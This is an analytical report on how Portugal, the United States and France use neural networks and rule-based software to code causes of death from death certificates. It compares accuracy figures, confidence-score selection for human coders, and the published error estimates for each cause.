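Portugal's Directorate-General of Health developed AUTOCOD, a neural network that assigns the underlying cause of death directly from free text. It can also use autopsy reports and clinical bulletins. *Real-Time Classification of Causes of Death Using AI* (Pita Ferreira, 2023) compared its results with those of human coders on 330,098 death certificates from January 2016 to early August 2019. The study excluded neonatal, perinatal and maternal deaths, which AUTOCOD had not been trained to code.

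AUTOCOD and the coders chose the same ICD chapter for about 88% of deaths. Chapters are the broadest groups in the ICD, such as cancers and other tumours or circulatory diseases, so matching them is much easier than matching the full code. Recall was 0.95 for tumours, 0.91 for circulatory diseases and 0.90 for respiratory diseases in normal periods, but only 0.67 for infectious diseases and 0.28 for skin diseases.

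The study also reports 94% agreement on blocks, the smaller groups within a chapter, for the three most common chapters. This figure can't cover all the deaths in those chapters, because AUTOCOD put only about 92% of them in the right chapter. It seems to leave out deaths that AUTOCOD placed in a different chapter.

Errors in the two directions often cancel out in the totals, but not always. AUTOCOD assigned 43,057 deaths to respiratory diseases, 7% more than the coders did, and 19,382 to endocrine, nutritional and metabolic diseases, 18% more. It counted 40% fewer deaths from skin diseases.

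Pita Ferreira mainly examined whether AUTOCOD still worked when deaths surged and doctors had less time to write death certificates. Agreement on the ICD chapter did not change in ordinary periods of excess mortality, but it fell to 85% on the most extreme days. Only 6,240 certificates came from those days, and all of them predate COVID-19, for which AUTOCOD had no code.

The coders could see AUTOCOD's suggestions from 26 July 2019, so their codes were not fully independent of it in the last two weeks of the study. This could only have had a small effect on the comparison, which covered more than three and a half years. At the time of the study, AUTOCOD supported the coders but did not replace them.

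### Scores on all certificates and on rejected ones

| Model | Input | Output | Test certificates | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French, 2020 | Coded conditions | Underlying cause, full code | 80,000 | 97.8% agreement |
| French, 2022 | Certifier's text | All conditions, full codes | 30,000 | F-measure 0.943 |
| AUTOCOD | Certifier's text | Underlying cause, ICD chapter | 330,098 | About 88% agreement |

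These results can't be used to rank the models, because each model did a different task. They also don't show how well a model would do on the certificates that a rule-based system rejects, which are harder on average because the system has already coded many of the simple ones. An office with Iris/MUSE most needs help with these rejected certificates, and France later used neural networks on them in production.

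In the French results from 2020, the network's overall score does not show how well it did on the certificates that Iris rejected. Iris matched the database on 74.5% of all certificates and 92.5% of those it accepted, so it must have accepted about 80.5% (74.5 ÷ 92.5) and rejected about 15,600 of the 80,000. If all 1,777 of the network's mismatches were among the rejected certificates, it agreed with the database on only 89% of those certificates. If the mismatches were spread evenly across all certificates, it agreed on 97.8%.

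A model that agrees with coders on 90% of rejected certificates may be better than one that agrees on 95% of all certificates. If the first model also agreed with coders on 99% of accepted certificates, its overall agreement would be about 97%.

The test was also easier than production because every condition already had a code, so Iris could not reject a certificate because a phrase was missing from its dictionary. This probably helps explain why it rejected only about 20% in the test but 38% of French certificates for 2018 and 2019.

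### MedCoder in the United States

The United States put machine learning into national production on 6 June 2022. Its system, MedCoder, uses a model for the first step of coding and keeps the old rules for the second. The National Center for Health Statistics' *MedCoder*, the agency's own description, sets out the stages:

1. Text processing deals with spelling mistakes and different terms for the same condition, with the help of a dictionary. Rules also analyse the sequence of causes on the certificate.
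2. A machine-learning model, trained on several years of coded certificates, gives ICD-10 codes to the more frequent causes of death.
3. Further rules turn these into a final set of multiple causes.
4. ACME, the rule-based program from the older system, selects the underlying cause.

For the breast cancer certificate, the first two stages would have to produce C78.0 from "lung mets" and C50.9 from "CA breast". ACME would then select C50.9 as the underlying cause, using the same decision tables as before. A mistake by the model can still change the result, because ACME uses only the codes it receives.

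MedCoder improves on the old system mainly by handling unfamiliar wording. Robert Anderson, who heads mortality statistics at NCHS, gave an example in Popular Science's *Machine learning is finally helping us track COVID deaths faster*. If a certifier wrote "Delta variant", the old system would not find the term in its dictionary and would send the certificate to a human coder. MedCoder assigns U07.1, the code for COVID-19.

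The old system was also weak on overdose deaths. In 2018 it coded 79% of all certificates but only 33% of those for overdoses, according to the National Center for Health Statistics' *Strengthening the Data Infrastructure for Outcomes Research on Mortality* (2023), the final report of the project that funded part of the work. NCHS and the National Library of Medicine built a database of drug names, including synonyms and misspellings found on real certificates. They also wrote rules for context, so that "antibiotic-resistant" does not count as a mention of a drug. MedCoder now identifies drugs before it assigns the causes of death, and a forensic toxicologist reviews possible new terms. The report does not give the share of overdose deaths that MedCoder codes automatically.

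Building the system took much more work than NCHS expected. Coders had interpreted some causes differently, and staff had to settle those differences before they could use the records for training.

MedCoder automatically rejects complex causes of death and ones that are often miscoded, according to HHS's *MedCoder*, the system's entry in the US health department's inventory of AI uses. Coders then code or review the certificates with these causes. BLS, by contrast, withholds a code when its probability is too low. The HHS entry doesn't list the rejected causes or explain how MedCoder identifies complex ones.

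### What NCHS has published about MedCoder

The share of certificates coded automatically has risen, though official figures differ on the amount. Sutton (2022), in *National Vital Statistics System (NVSS) Updates*, gives 86% since MedCoder's launch and about 70% for the old system. HHS gives over 85%, up from 70–75%. CDC's *A Timelier Understanding of Death* gives the highest figure for MedCoder, "nearly 90%", and puts the old system below 75%. The sources also differ on the old system's share, which the final report puts at 79% for 2018. New COVID-19 terms may have lowered that share after 2018, but none of these sources explains the difference.

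With about three million deaths a year, raising the share of certificates coded automatically from 70–75% to 85% means coders handle 300,000 to 450,000 fewer certificates annually. HHS estimates the savings at hundreds of thousands of dollars. The figures are also available sooner, because MedCoder codes a certificate in minutes instead of the one to two weeks manual coding takes.

HHS writes that deaths are "automatically and accurately coded", but its entry gives no accuracy figure. The agency's description of MedCoder, the final report, and the slides by Sutton and by Anderson don't give one either. None of them includes the share of accepted codes that a coder would change, or precision and recall for particular causes. If MedCoder accepts 85% of three million certificates a year, an error rate of 1% would mean 25,500 wrong codes, and a rate of 5% would mean 127,500.

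NCHS has experience with this kind of measurement. It checked ACME against hand-coded samples, and *A methodological study of quality control procedures for mortality medical coding* (Harris and French, 1980) evaluated how the agency verified its coders' work. The HHS entry gives "Limited documentation for review" as the answer to whether information on the system, including performance metrics, is available for review within the agency.

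The same entry classifies MedCoder as neither rights-impacting nor safety-impacting, two categories from federal rules on AI. It lists "No" for whether the system disseminates information to the public and "N/A" for how the agency ensures compliance with information-quality guidelines. MedCoder does not publish anything itself, but its codes go into the national mortality statistics.

To avoid a break in the middle of a year, NCHS paused coding for about two weeks in June 2022 and reprocessed all the 2022 deaths it had already received, while it finished 2021 with the old system. Any break should therefore fall between 2021 and 2022. Anderson told Popular Science that the data before and after the change were comparable. Neither Sutton's slides nor the final report includes bridge-coding results that would let users check this for each cause of death.

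The next change will be to ICD-11. In his 2023 slides, Anderson listed converting MedCoder to the new classification "if possible", or otherwise using a separate ICD-11 dictionary or another method. He scheduled the software work for 2024 and 2025, and a comparability study with both automatic and manual coding for 2026 and 2027. All coders would have to requalify, and the switch would happen no earlier than January 2028.

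## France codes the deaths of 2018 and 2019 with a neural network

CépiDc has published estimates, for each cause of death, of how often its system assigns the code a human coder would have assigned. NCHS has not published such estimates for MedCoder. The French estimates cover the deaths of 2018 and 2019, for which a neural network coded about a third of all death certificates.

### A backlog of 447,837 certificates

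CépiDc had not started coding the deaths of 2018 and 2019 when COVID-19 arrived. Its coders worked on the deaths of 2020 instead, through 2021 and 2022. The 447,837 certificates from 2018 and 2019 that Iris/MUSE had rejected, 38% of the total, still had no underlying cause. *Les statistiques provisoires sur les causes de décès en 2018 et 2019* (Clanché, Razakamanana and colleagues, 2023) describes how CépiDc and Drees dealt with them.

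Coders had handled nearly 300,000 of the certificates for 2020, or 44%, according to CépiDc-Inserm (2026). If that took about two years, they would have needed about three more to clear the backlog, and the deaths of 2021 and 2022 were already waiting to be coded.

The team first considered hot-deck imputation, a standard way to fill gaps in survey data. Each uncoded certificate would receive the cause of death from a coded certificate for a similar person, matched on details such as age, sex and the circumstances of death. This can produce good totals if the coded certificates resemble the uncoded ones, but here they did not, because Iris/MUSE accepts the simpler certificates. In 2016, the median certificate had six words, while the median among those that needed a coder was eight. Only 4% of those needing a coder listed a single cause, compared with 14.5% of all certificates. Age and sex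 are also weak predictors of a particular person's cause of death. Most of the information about the cause is in the certifier's text, so the team needed a method that could use it.

### From the certificate to a string of codes

The team built on the earlier French research models, which had handled the two coding steps separately. The new network, a transformer, codes every condition and then proposes the underlying cause.

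Zambetta and colleagues show how the software processes the breast cancer certificate from the start of this report. It first joins everything into one line of text: paper certificate, 2017 form, woman, age 55, year 2017, then each line of the certifier's words, preceded by a marker, and finally "natural death". A last marker shows where the underlying cause goes. The correct output has the same layout, with R09.2, J90, C78.0 and C50.9 in place of the certifier's words and C50.9 again after the last marker.

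The network turns each word into a list of about 500 numbers and adds information about its position. A mechanism called attention then calculates how much the other words should count in interpreting each word, which helps with ambiguous abbreviations such as "IRA". Like the 2022 research model, the network produces one code at a time, and it keeps the most probable code at each step. The team also tried following several possible sequences at once, but this took much longer and gave little improvement.

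The team trained the final version, which has 96 million weights, on about 5.3 million coded certificates. The model's vocabulary contains 117,443 words for the input and 6,155 codes and markers for the output. CépiDc chose a fairly simple design and trained it from scratch because, according to Coudin and Robert, the centre wanted full control over the procedure, including the training data.

Because the network handles words one by one, it can miscode a phrase. One certifier wrote "sepsis streptocoque", which has its own code, A40.9. An early version of the network gave two codes, one for unspecified sepsis and one for streptococcus. That version reproduced the coders' full list of causes, in the right order, for 77.7% of rejected certificates from 2016 and 2017.

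Unlike Iris/MUSE, the network always gives an answer, however strange the certificate, so CépiDc needed another way to find the doubtful ones.

### The provisional figures of December 2022

For the first release, the team had three ways to choose the underlying cause. The first was to use the network's own proposal. The other two started by running Iris/MUSE on the codes the network had predicted. This has the advantage of applying WHO's rules directly, but Iris/MUSE produced a clear answer for only 84% of the test certificates. For the rest, the team could use either the first network's proposal or that of a second network, trained on certificates that are difficult for Iris/MUSE.

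The team compared the three methods on rejected certificates from 2016 and 2017, which coders had already coded. It also tested a combination of the methods, using hand-written rules to select one method for tumours, another for digestive diseases and so on.

| Method | Same underlying cause as coders | Distance from coders' totals |
|---|---|---|
| Network's own proposal | 81.9% | 783 |
| Iris/MUSE on predicted codes, otherwise the network | 85.3% | 1,077 |
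| Iris/MUSE on predicted codes, otherwise the extra network | 84.1% | 988 |
| Combination with hand-written rules | 83.4% | 336 |

The last column is a chi-squared statistic, which adds up the gaps between the predicted and actual totals for each cause, scaled by the size of the cause, so lower is better. The team chose the combination because its totals were much closer to the actual ones, even though it agreed with coders on fewer certificates than Iris/MUSE did. That choice made sense for publishing national totals, but it made the individual codes slightly worse.

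Some of the rules, whose code is in the annex to CépiDc-Inserm's *Methodological note on provisional 2018-2019 cause of death data*, were crude. If any of the three methods proposed homicide, the rules assigned X99, assault with a sharp object, whatever the weapon. This made the homicide count more accurate but the detailed code meaningless. Similar rules raised the counts for tuberculosis, viral hepatitis, pregnancy and congenital conditions, all of which the models tended to miss.

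Clanché and colleagues also acknowledge that they wrote the rules and tested them on the same data, which makes the results look better than they would on new certificates.

France sent the provisional figures to Eurostat at the end of December 2022. Eurostat's automatic checks led CépiDc to correct just under 300 records, mostly because the network had used codes from older versions of ICD-10.

### A second model chooses among four proposals

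For the final data, the team replaced the hand-written rules with another model. It also trained a better version of the main network and kept the older one. The new version used the type of certificate and the manner of death, such as accident or suicide, that the certifier had ticked on the new form. Each network proposed an underlying cause, and Iris/MUSE proposed one from each network's list of codes, so each certificate had up to four proposals.

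The second model is a smaller neural network, trained on 482,149 manually coded certificates to choose among the four proposed codes. Its inputs include the four codes, the probabilities from the two main networks, the number of causes on the certificate and the number of proposals that agree, which was among the most useful inputs. For the breast cancer certificate, all four proposals should be C50.9, so the choice makes no difference. The model can also predict that all four are wrong, in which case CépiDc uses the code from Iris/MUSE and the newer network.

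On hand-coded test certificates, the newer network alone matched the coders' underlying cause 78.5% of the time. Running Iris/MUSE on its codes raised this to 79.5%, and letting the second model choose raised it to 81.9%.

### How CépiDc chose certificates for its coders

Between February and June 2023, coders worked on about 37,000 certificates from the two years. Hebbache, Robert and colleagues (2023), in *Rapport de Production*, list the reasons for choosing them:

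| Reason for manual coding | 2018 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Member of a national research panel | 9,892 | 9,705 |
| Death of special public health interest | 3,272 | 3,171 |
| Low confidence score in a weak category | 4,833 | 5,559 |
| Possible homicide, drug dependence or tuberculosis | 357 | 393 |

The first group, more than half of the certificates, was included because the people who died belonged to a research panel that follows 4% of the population, chosen by date of birth. The second group consisted of rejected certificates for children, maternal deaths and people with HIV. Only the third group was selected using the confidence score. The groups overlap slightly.

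The score estimates the probability that the underlying cause predicted by the network matches the one a coder would have given. The team compared the two codes on certificates from 2016 and 2017, recording a 1 when they matched and a 0 when they did not, and fitted a linear regression to predict that result. The most informative variable by far was the predicted cause itself, because the network is much more accurate for some causes than others. The regression also used the length of the certificate, the network's probability for its first choice, the gap between its first and second choices, and whether different methods gave the same code.

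The regression explained only about 20% of the variation, so the score is a weak guide to any single certificate, but it is still useful for ranking them. In a simulation on 2016 and 2017 certificates, agreement without any manual coding was 82%. Sending coders the quarter with the lowest scores raised it to 91%, which halved the number of errors. If the office had picked certificates at random, coders would have needed about half of them to achieve the same reduction.

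CépiDc did not simply send the lowest scores in the whole country to its coders. It set a target for precision in each category of the European shortlist, first 90% and then 92.5%, and worked out how many certificates coders would have to handle to reach it. The calculation starts from this formula:

overall precision = a + (1 − a) × precision of the model's codes

Here, a is the share of deaths in the category that Iris/MUSE or a coder has already coded, and the formula assumes those codes are all correct. Suppose a category has 1,000 deaths, of which 600 already have a code. To reach 90% overall, the model must be right on 300 of the other 400, a precision of 75%. If, according to the simulation, it would be right on only 260, coders have to correct 40 errors. If half of the lowest-scoring certificates are wrong, they need to code 80 certificates to correct those 40.

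In practice, 12 categories fell short of the targets. For viral hepatitis, the simulation showed that coders would need to handle the 101 least certain certificates to reach 90%, and another 76 to reach 92.5%. The coders finished all the certificates needed for the first target but ran out of time for the second, completing about 65% of those for 2018 and 82% for 2019.

The target is easy to meet in a category that Iris/MUSE mostly codes. If a is 0.9, overall precision is at least 90% even when all of the model's codes are wrong. Precision also doesn't count deaths that the model has put in a different category. CépiDc addressed this for homicide, drug dependence and tuberculosis, the last group in the table, by having coders look at certificates where at least one model had suggested the cause but the second model had chosen something else. For homicide, coders also looked at certificates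 with the box for violence by another person ticked.

### Agreement with a conventional campaign

The final data appeared in September 2023. Depending on the source, Iris/MUSE had coded 62% to 64% of the certificates, the neural network 33% to 34%, and people 3%.

To estimate the new method's effect, Zambetta and colleagues applied it to 797,651 certificates from 2016, 2017, 2020 and 2021 that Iris/MUSE or a coder had already coded. They simulated manual coding by counting a certificate as correct if the selection method would have sent it to a coder.

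| Certificates | Same full ICD-10 code | Same shortlist category |
|---|---|---|
| Those that people would otherwise have coded | 84.1% | 89.3% |
| All | 93.4% | 95.6% |

The figures for all certificates are higher because they include the ones that Iris/MUSE codes by itself. A conventional campaign would have used the same software and got the same codes, so these certificates count as 100% agreement. They made up about 58% of the test:

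0.58 × 100% + 0.42 × 84.1% ≈ 93.3%

The remaining difference is due to rounding. The 93.4% therefore measures how closely the new method reproduces the old one. It does not show how many codes are correct, because an error by Iris/MUSE would appear in both campaigns and count as a match.

The 100% is slightly too high, because CépiDc skipped many of its usual checks on accepted codes for 2018 and 2019. For example, Iris/MUSE sometimes selects a benign tumour on a certificate that also mentions cancer. Experts usually review such cases, but they did not review the 435 that needed it in 2018. Based on the lists in Hebbache and colleagues' report, the checks that CépiDc skipped entirely would have covered roughly 6,000 certificates that year, or 1% of the total. Those checks could hardly have changed the overall agreement, but they might matter for a rare cause.

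The coders' work raised agreement on the rejected certificates from 81.9% to 84.1%. A certificate selected by the confidence score raised agreement 2.4 times as much as one chosen at random, and a certificate for a death of special public health interest raised it 1.6 times as much. Since the models were wrong on about 18% of all rejected certificates, the factor of 2.4 implies that coders would change about 43% of the codes on certificates selected by the score.

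Manual coding also improved on the provisional data more than the new models did. Excluding COVID-19 deaths, the provisional method reached 91.4% on the new test and the final method 93.2%. Targeted manual coding accounted for 1.2 percentage points of the gain and better models for 0.6.

The note with the provisional data had given a higher figure, 93.0%, for the same method. That earlier test used the certificates on which the team had tuned its rules, and staff had already tidied up the text. The certificates for 2018 and 2019 still contained many spelling mistakes. The two tests also covered different years, so tuning and tidying may not explain the whole difference.

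### The warnings

Zambetta and colleagues also compared the number of deaths that each method assigned to each shortlist category and published the results next to the national figures. Some of the estimates, with the advice for users, were:

| Cause | Estimated error in the count | Advice |
|---|---|---|
| Other external causes | −37% | Do not interpret the trend, and combine with larger categories |
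| Accidental poisoning | −8% | The fall from 2019 to 2020 is probably a little steeper |
| Blood diseases | −7% | The rise from 2017 to 2018 may be larger |
| Dementia | +2% | The fall from 2019 to 2020 may be smaller |
| Other malignant tumours | +2% | The apparent rise in 2018 and 2019 cannot be interpreted |

An undercount of 37% means that the new method found 63 deaths where a conventional campaign would have found 100. CépiDc did not adjust the published counts for these errors.

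The team used a statistical test to separate real discrepancies from chance. The test treated the number of deaths from each cause as a Poisson variable, which typically varies by about the square root of its average. A category with 100 deaths varies by about 10, so an error of 5%, or 5 deaths, would not stand out. One with 40,000 deaths varies by about 200, so an error of 2%, or 800 deaths, would be obvious and can deserve a warning.

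The models often misidentified deaths from skin diseases, but the deaths they missed and the deaths they wrongly included cancelled out in the total. The F-measure was below 0.9 for 10 of the 71 categories, and CépiDc advised caution with the counts and trends for those 10.

The estimates are uncertain because they come from other years. France introduced a new certificate form in 2018, with boxes for the manner of death, and the Paris forensic institute began sending its findings directly. Zambetta and colleagues think these changes may explain some of the discrepancy for "other external causes", so the 37% is less reliable than the smaller figures.

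A rule change unrelated to the network also affected comparisons between the two years. From 2019, CépiDc stopped accepting unspecified cardiac arrest as an underlying cause and counted such deaths as "unknown cause". In 2018, 4,711 deaths were still coded as unspecified cardiac arrest, so part of the fall in heart disease deaths in 2019 came from the new rule.

### Releasing figures with known errors

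Under the EU's 24-month deadline, the figures for 2018 were due at the end of 2020 and those for 2019 a year later. By December 2022, France had missed both deadlines, and Eurostat needed French data to calculate totals for the whole EU. French researchers and officials also lacked a complete picture of mortality just before the pandemic to compare with 2020.

The provisional release met these needs for the large causes. It confirmed, for instance, that deaths from lung cancer were still falling and deaths from pancreatic cancer were rising. But Clanché and colleagues said they could not give a clear account of trends in infectious diseases, digestive diseases or external causes, which together made up about an eighth of all deaths. According to the note to Eurostat, nobody had yet analysed the results by region, age or sex. CépiDc promised final data by mid-2023, after manual checks, and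 delivered them a few months late.

The final release still contained errors, but CépiDc could estimate them because its coders had coded many similar certificates in other years. Coudin and Robert consider it an advantage of machine learning that an office can measure, analyse and document a model's errors. Conventional coding campaigns also produce errors, but offices rarely publish estimates of them for each cause. The 2018 and 2019 figures may therefore seem less accurate, compared with other years, than they are.

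How much the errors matter depends on how the data are used. For national totals of common causes, an error of 2% is a small problem compared with having no figures for several more years. Someone studying accidental poisoning could still use the data with care, but the category "other external causes" is of little use on its own. Researchers who work with individual records face a larger problem. The 84.1% includes the certificates that coders handled, and without them agreement was about 83%. If the test is a good guide, a coder would have chosen a different detailed code for about one in six of the deaths that the network coded, or some 68,000 over the two years. Researchers can at least identify the deaths that the network coded, because CépiDc's database records how each death was coded and, for those the network coded, the confidence score.

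In 2017, the French Official Statistics Authority gave CépiDc's cause-of-death statistics a quality label for five years. CépiDc did not ask to renew it at the end of 2022 because it had not yet resolved its delays, and it applied again only in 2025. CépiDc normally does not revise its figures after release, but it lists the provisional data for 2018 and 2019 as the exception.

The share of manual coding was also unusually low. Zambetta and colleagues concluded that coders needed to do more work on the weak categories, and CépiDc raised the share from 3% to 14% for the deaths of 2021.

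## How France has divided the work between machine and coders since 2021

CépiDc started coding the deaths of 2021 in September 2022, while it was catching up on 2018 and 2019. It kept the emergency method's mix of Iris/MUSE, coders and the neural network, but gave coders a much larger share of the work. They coded 93,000 certificates for 2021, compared with about 37,000 for 2018 and 2019 together. In their report on the 2021 deaths, Hebbache and colleagues described the process as close to the one CépiDc intended to use permanently.

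By the next year the method was routine. According to Boulet, Hebbache and colleagues (2025), in *Rapport de Production sur les causes de décès en 2022*, CépiDc decides how many certificates to give coders by how many the staff can finish before the deadline. The model codes whatever remains. The same team's report on the following year, Boulet, Hebbache and colleagues (2025), in *Rapport de production sur les causes médicales de décès survenus en 2023*, gives the split for all three years:

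| Coded by | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iris/MUSE | 406,000 (61%) | 415,000 (61%) | 399,000 (62%) |
| Model | 149,000 (23%) | 160,000 (24%) | 133,000 (21%) |
| People | 93,000 (14%) | 87,000 (13%) | 95,000 (15%) |
| No certificate received | 13,000 (2%) | 14,000 (2%) | 13,000 (2%) |

CépiDc also delivers the figures sooner. It sent Eurostat the 2022 data in September 2024 and the 2023 data on 26 June 2025, about six months before the EU deadline.

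CépiDc uses the network twice in each campaign. The previous year's version first proposes codes for every rejected certificate, and CépiDc uses the confidence scores to help decide which certificates go to coders. When the coders have almost finished, CépiDc retrains the network with their new codes and uses it on the remaining certificates. For 2023, the final training set had 5.9 million certificates, none of them coded by the network, which keeps it from learning its own mistakes.

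### What the 95,000 manually coded certificates are for

| Group, deaths of 2023 | Certificates |
|---|---|
| Random draws | 36,436 |
| Members of the national research panel | 10,116 |
| Low confidence in the underlying cause | 33,153 |
| Low predicted quality of the full list of causes | 7,877 |
| Sensitive deaths | 2,760 |
| Recoded at the end of the campaign | 4,304 |

The first two groups make up about half of the manual coding. The largest random draw took 10.7% of the year's certificates, and coders handled the 24,678 of these that Iris/MUSE had rejected. CépiDc used some of the hand-coded certificates to train the network and kept the rest as a random audit sample for measuring the model's errors. It also keeps the research panel out of training. Panel membership depends only on date of birth, so these certificates work like another random draw.

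CépiDc could not measure the model's overall performance from the targeted certificates, because they are harder than average. It also cannot use the randomly drawn audit sample to measure how often Iris/MUSE is wrong, because coders do not recode the certificates that Iris/MUSE accepted.

The next group is the certificates on which the model is least likely to be right. CépiDc has raised its precision target for each shortlist category from 92.5% to 97%, and works towards it in steps. For 2023, the step from 94% to 95% sent 4,599 certificates to coders and the step from 96% to 97% sent 12,593, because more categories fall short of a higher target.

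This work is concentrated in a few categories. CépiDc's plan for 2023 gave coders 4,838 certificates that the model had placed under "other accidents" and 3,602 under accidental falls, but none under breast cancer, lung cancer or suicide. If Iris/MUSE rejected the breast cancer certificate from the start of this report, a coder would probably see it only if it was selected in a random draw or included in the research panel.

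For 2023, CépiDc also began to target errors in the full list of causes. It scores each list by comparing the model's sequence of codes with the coders', using an adapted version of BLEU, a measure from machine translation. The last line of Part 1 counts three times as much as each line above it, because it often contains the underlying cause. On the four-line breast cancer certificate, a wrong code for the pleural effusion would reduce the score from 1 to about 0.83, while a wrong code for the breast cancer would reduce it to 0.5.

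Nobody knows the real score until a coder has coded the certificate, so another neural network predicts it. In a test, the 10% of certificates with the lowest predicted scores included 46% of those with the lowest real scores, whereas a random selection would have included 10%. CépiDc chose 10,296 certificates this way, in four batches, but the coders ran out of time and the model coded the last batch.

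Manual coding made the most difference for violent deaths, raising the share of lists that matched the coders' exactly by 11 percentage points for transport accidents and 10 for suicides. The model can correctly code a death as a suicide and still miscode the injuries. Across all the certificates that people would otherwise have coded, the model reproduced the full list 56.4% of the time, and manual coding raised this to 74.9%. Researchers who study multiple causes therefore face more disagreement than those who use only the underlying cause.

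### HIV, maternal and child deaths

CépiDc treats some deaths as "sensitive" and does not leave their coding to the model. These include any death with HIV on the certificate, maternal deaths and many deaths of children under 15. WHO asks countries to take particular care with such deaths because they are important for public health.

Another reason for care is that a single coding error has a larger proportional effect on a small total. Fouillet and colleagues count 60 deaths from complications of pregnancy and childbirth in France in 2024, and 201 from HIV. One wrongly coded maternal death would change the maternal total by almost 2%, while one wrongly coded lung cancer death would barely change a total of more than 31,000. The model also has few examples of rare causes to learn from.

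For 2023, CépiDc identified 2,890 sensitive deaths that Iris/MUSE had not coded:

| Type of death | Certificates |
|---|---|
| Under 28 days old | 1,198 |
| From 28 days to under 15 years | 1,048 |
| Certificate mentions HIV or AIDS | 567 |
| Maternal | 77 |

When Iris/MUSE codes a sensitive death, someone on the coding team usually checks the result. For older children, CépiDc checks violent deaths and certain diseases, but not common childhood cancers such as leukaemia.

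As in the emergency campaign, coders also looked for missed cases of tuberculosis and drug dependence. They reviewed all 182 certificates on which the network had found tuberculosis but the final underlying cause was something else. They did the same for 210 possible deaths from drug dependence.

### How much the coders add

Boulet and colleagues evaluated the 2023 method by simulating it on 958,679 certificates from 2016, 2017 and 2020 to 2023. They compared the results with those of a conventional campaign, in which coders would have handled all the certificates that Iris/MUSE rejected. The first two columns below cover only the certificates that coders would have handled.

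| Method | Rejected: full code | Rejected: shortlist | All: full code | All: shortlist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network's first choice | 79.2% | 86.0% | 91.5% | 94.3% |
| Iris/MUSE applied to the network's codes | 80.3% | 86.7% | 92.0% | 94.6% |
| Second model's choice | 81.7% | 87.8% | 92.5% | 95.0% |
| Second model's choice plus manual coding | 91.6% | 94.8% | 96.6% | 97.9% |

The second model adds 1.4 percentage points to what Iris/MUSE achieves with the network's codes. It now chooses among the network's three most probable codes and the one from Iris/MUSE. It used to receive proposals from a second network too, but CépiDc dropped that network for 2023 because the two had become very similar and took a lot of computing time.

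Manual coding adds much more, 9.9 percentage points. It also accounts for nearly all the improvement since the emergency campaign. For 2018 and 2019, the second model's choice matched the coders' on 81.9% of test certificates, about the same as now. Agreement after manual coding was 84.1% then and is 91.6% now. The comparison is approximate because the two tests used different certificates, but there is no sign that better models produced the gain.

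The simulation added the groups of manually coded certificates one at a time:

| Step | Test certificates added | Agreement on full code |
|---|---|---|
| Model only | | 81.7% |
| Sensitive deaths | 4,931 | 82.2% |
| Random draws and research panel | 77,830 | 85.8% |
| Low confidence in the underlying cause | 47,705 | 90.3% |
| Low predicted quality of the full list | 13,831 | 91.5% |
| Final checks of the model's codes | 648 | 91.6% |

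These figures imply that coders would change about 18% of the model's codes on certificates drawn at random and 37% on those with low confidence scores. The share for low-confidence certificates was about 43% in the emergency campaign, when coders handled only the most doubtful ones. As coders move on to less doubtful certificates, they find fewer errors per certificate.

CépiDc could correct more errors by replacing some of the randomly drawn certificates with targeted ones. But that would shrink the audit sample and make the estimates for rare causes less reliable. The random certificates also give the network ordinary examples to learn from.

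The 91.6% counts every manually coded certificate as a match. Taking those out shows how the model did on the certificates left to it. The simulation left it 246,509 of the 391,454 rejected certificates, or 63%, and all the disagreements were among them:

(100% − 91.6%) ÷ 0.63 ≈ 13%

If the same rate applies to the 133,000 deaths that the model coded for 2023, a coder would have chosen a different detailed code for about 18,000 of them. The number may be a little lower, because agreement was better on recent certificates. On the 2023 test certificates, overall agreement was 97.3% for the full code and 98.4% for the shortlist category.

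As with the 2018 and 2019 figures, the results for all certificates count every code from Iris/MUSE as a match.

### Errors that remain in the totals

Four shortlist categories still had a clear error in the estimated count:

| Cause | 2022 method | 2023 method |
|---|---|---|
| Dementia | +2.3% | +2% |
| Kidney diseases | −1.6% | −1.7% |
| Other accidents | −2% | −1.4% |
| Other external causes | −10% | −6.3% |

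"Other external causes" has improved most since the emergency campaign, when it was undercounted by an estimated 37%. It is now the only category with an F-measure below 0.9, whereas 10 categories were below that level during the campaign. The overcount of dementia has hardly changed, so the model seems to consistently assign dementia too often on some kinds of certificate.

During the campaign, CépiDc expected every category to reach 97% precision. In the later simulation, 11 categories fell short, down from 34 for 2022. Three were below 95%: blood diseases, events of undetermined intent and "other external causes". Skin diseases also missed the target, at 96.4%.

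Boulet and colleagues suggest two reasons for the shortfall. The selection of certificates involves chance, and correcting a code moves a death from one category to another, which can affect the precision of both. They have not yet calculated margins of error, so a category just below 97% may not really differ from one just above it.

Another problem, unrelated to the model, affects the count of deaths of undetermined intent. CépiDc has increasingly used the code Y34, an unspecified event of undetermined intent, when the certifier ticks the "undetermined" box and gives no informative cause. The number of deaths with the ticked box and this code rose from 293 in 2020 to 2,100 in 2023. Fouillet and colleagues exclude Y34 when they study trends in external causes because the box, introduced on the 2018 form, caused a break in the series.

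### The final checks

Before releasing the data, the coding team rechecks certificates that have doubtful-looking codes or concern sensitive deaths. A computer finds them with fixed rules, such as one that flags prostate cancer in a woman. For 2023, the team checked about 8,400 certificates and changed the underlying cause on 32% of them.

| Originally coded by | Checked | Underlying cause changed |
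|---|---|---|
| Iris/MUSE | 3,843 | 39% |
| Model | 1,800 | 32% |
| People | 2,718 | 22% |

CépiDc chose which certificates to check, so these percentages are not general error rates. The 39% changed among the 3,843 checked certificates from Iris/MUSE comes to about 1,500 corrections, or 0.4% of the roughly 400,000 certificates Iris/MUSE coded. The real error rate could be higher than 0.4%, since nobody reviewed most of the others, but the 39% is weak evidence of how many of those contain errors.

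Nor can the table rank the three ways of coding. Many of the certificates from Iris/MUSE were on the list because they matched a known fault in the software, so a high rate of change was likely. The reason for a check makes a large difference:

| Reason for the check | Checked | Underlying cause changed |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive deaths and other specific types | 4,476 | 13% |
| Known problems with Iris/MUSE | 2,609 | 65% |
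| Dictionary phrases with several possible codes | 678 | 23% |
| Rules that WHO changed in 2016 | 247 | 17% |
| More than one reason | 233 | 58% |
| Conflict with age or sex, or a forbidden code | 118 | 84% |

The word "sur" ("on") led to 936 of the checks, because Iris/MUSE can treat it as "due to" when the certifier meant something else. Coders changed the underlying cause on 89% of these certificates. They also checked 179 certificates that had the ambiguous abbreviation "IRA" and mentioned diabetes or certain kidney or urinary diseases, and changed the underlying cause on 23%.

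Some checks find few errors. Of 467 certificates that mentioned long COVID or a past infection, only 6% had their underlying cause changed. CépiDc uses such results to drop or narrow checks that take time and change little. The total number of certificates checked fell from about 11,000 for 2021, when 33% were changed, to 8,400 for 2023.

If a check changes the code, CépiDc counts the certificate as manually coded. Otherwise the certificate keeps its original label, so people have also reviewed some of the 399,000 certificates listed under Iris/MUSE.

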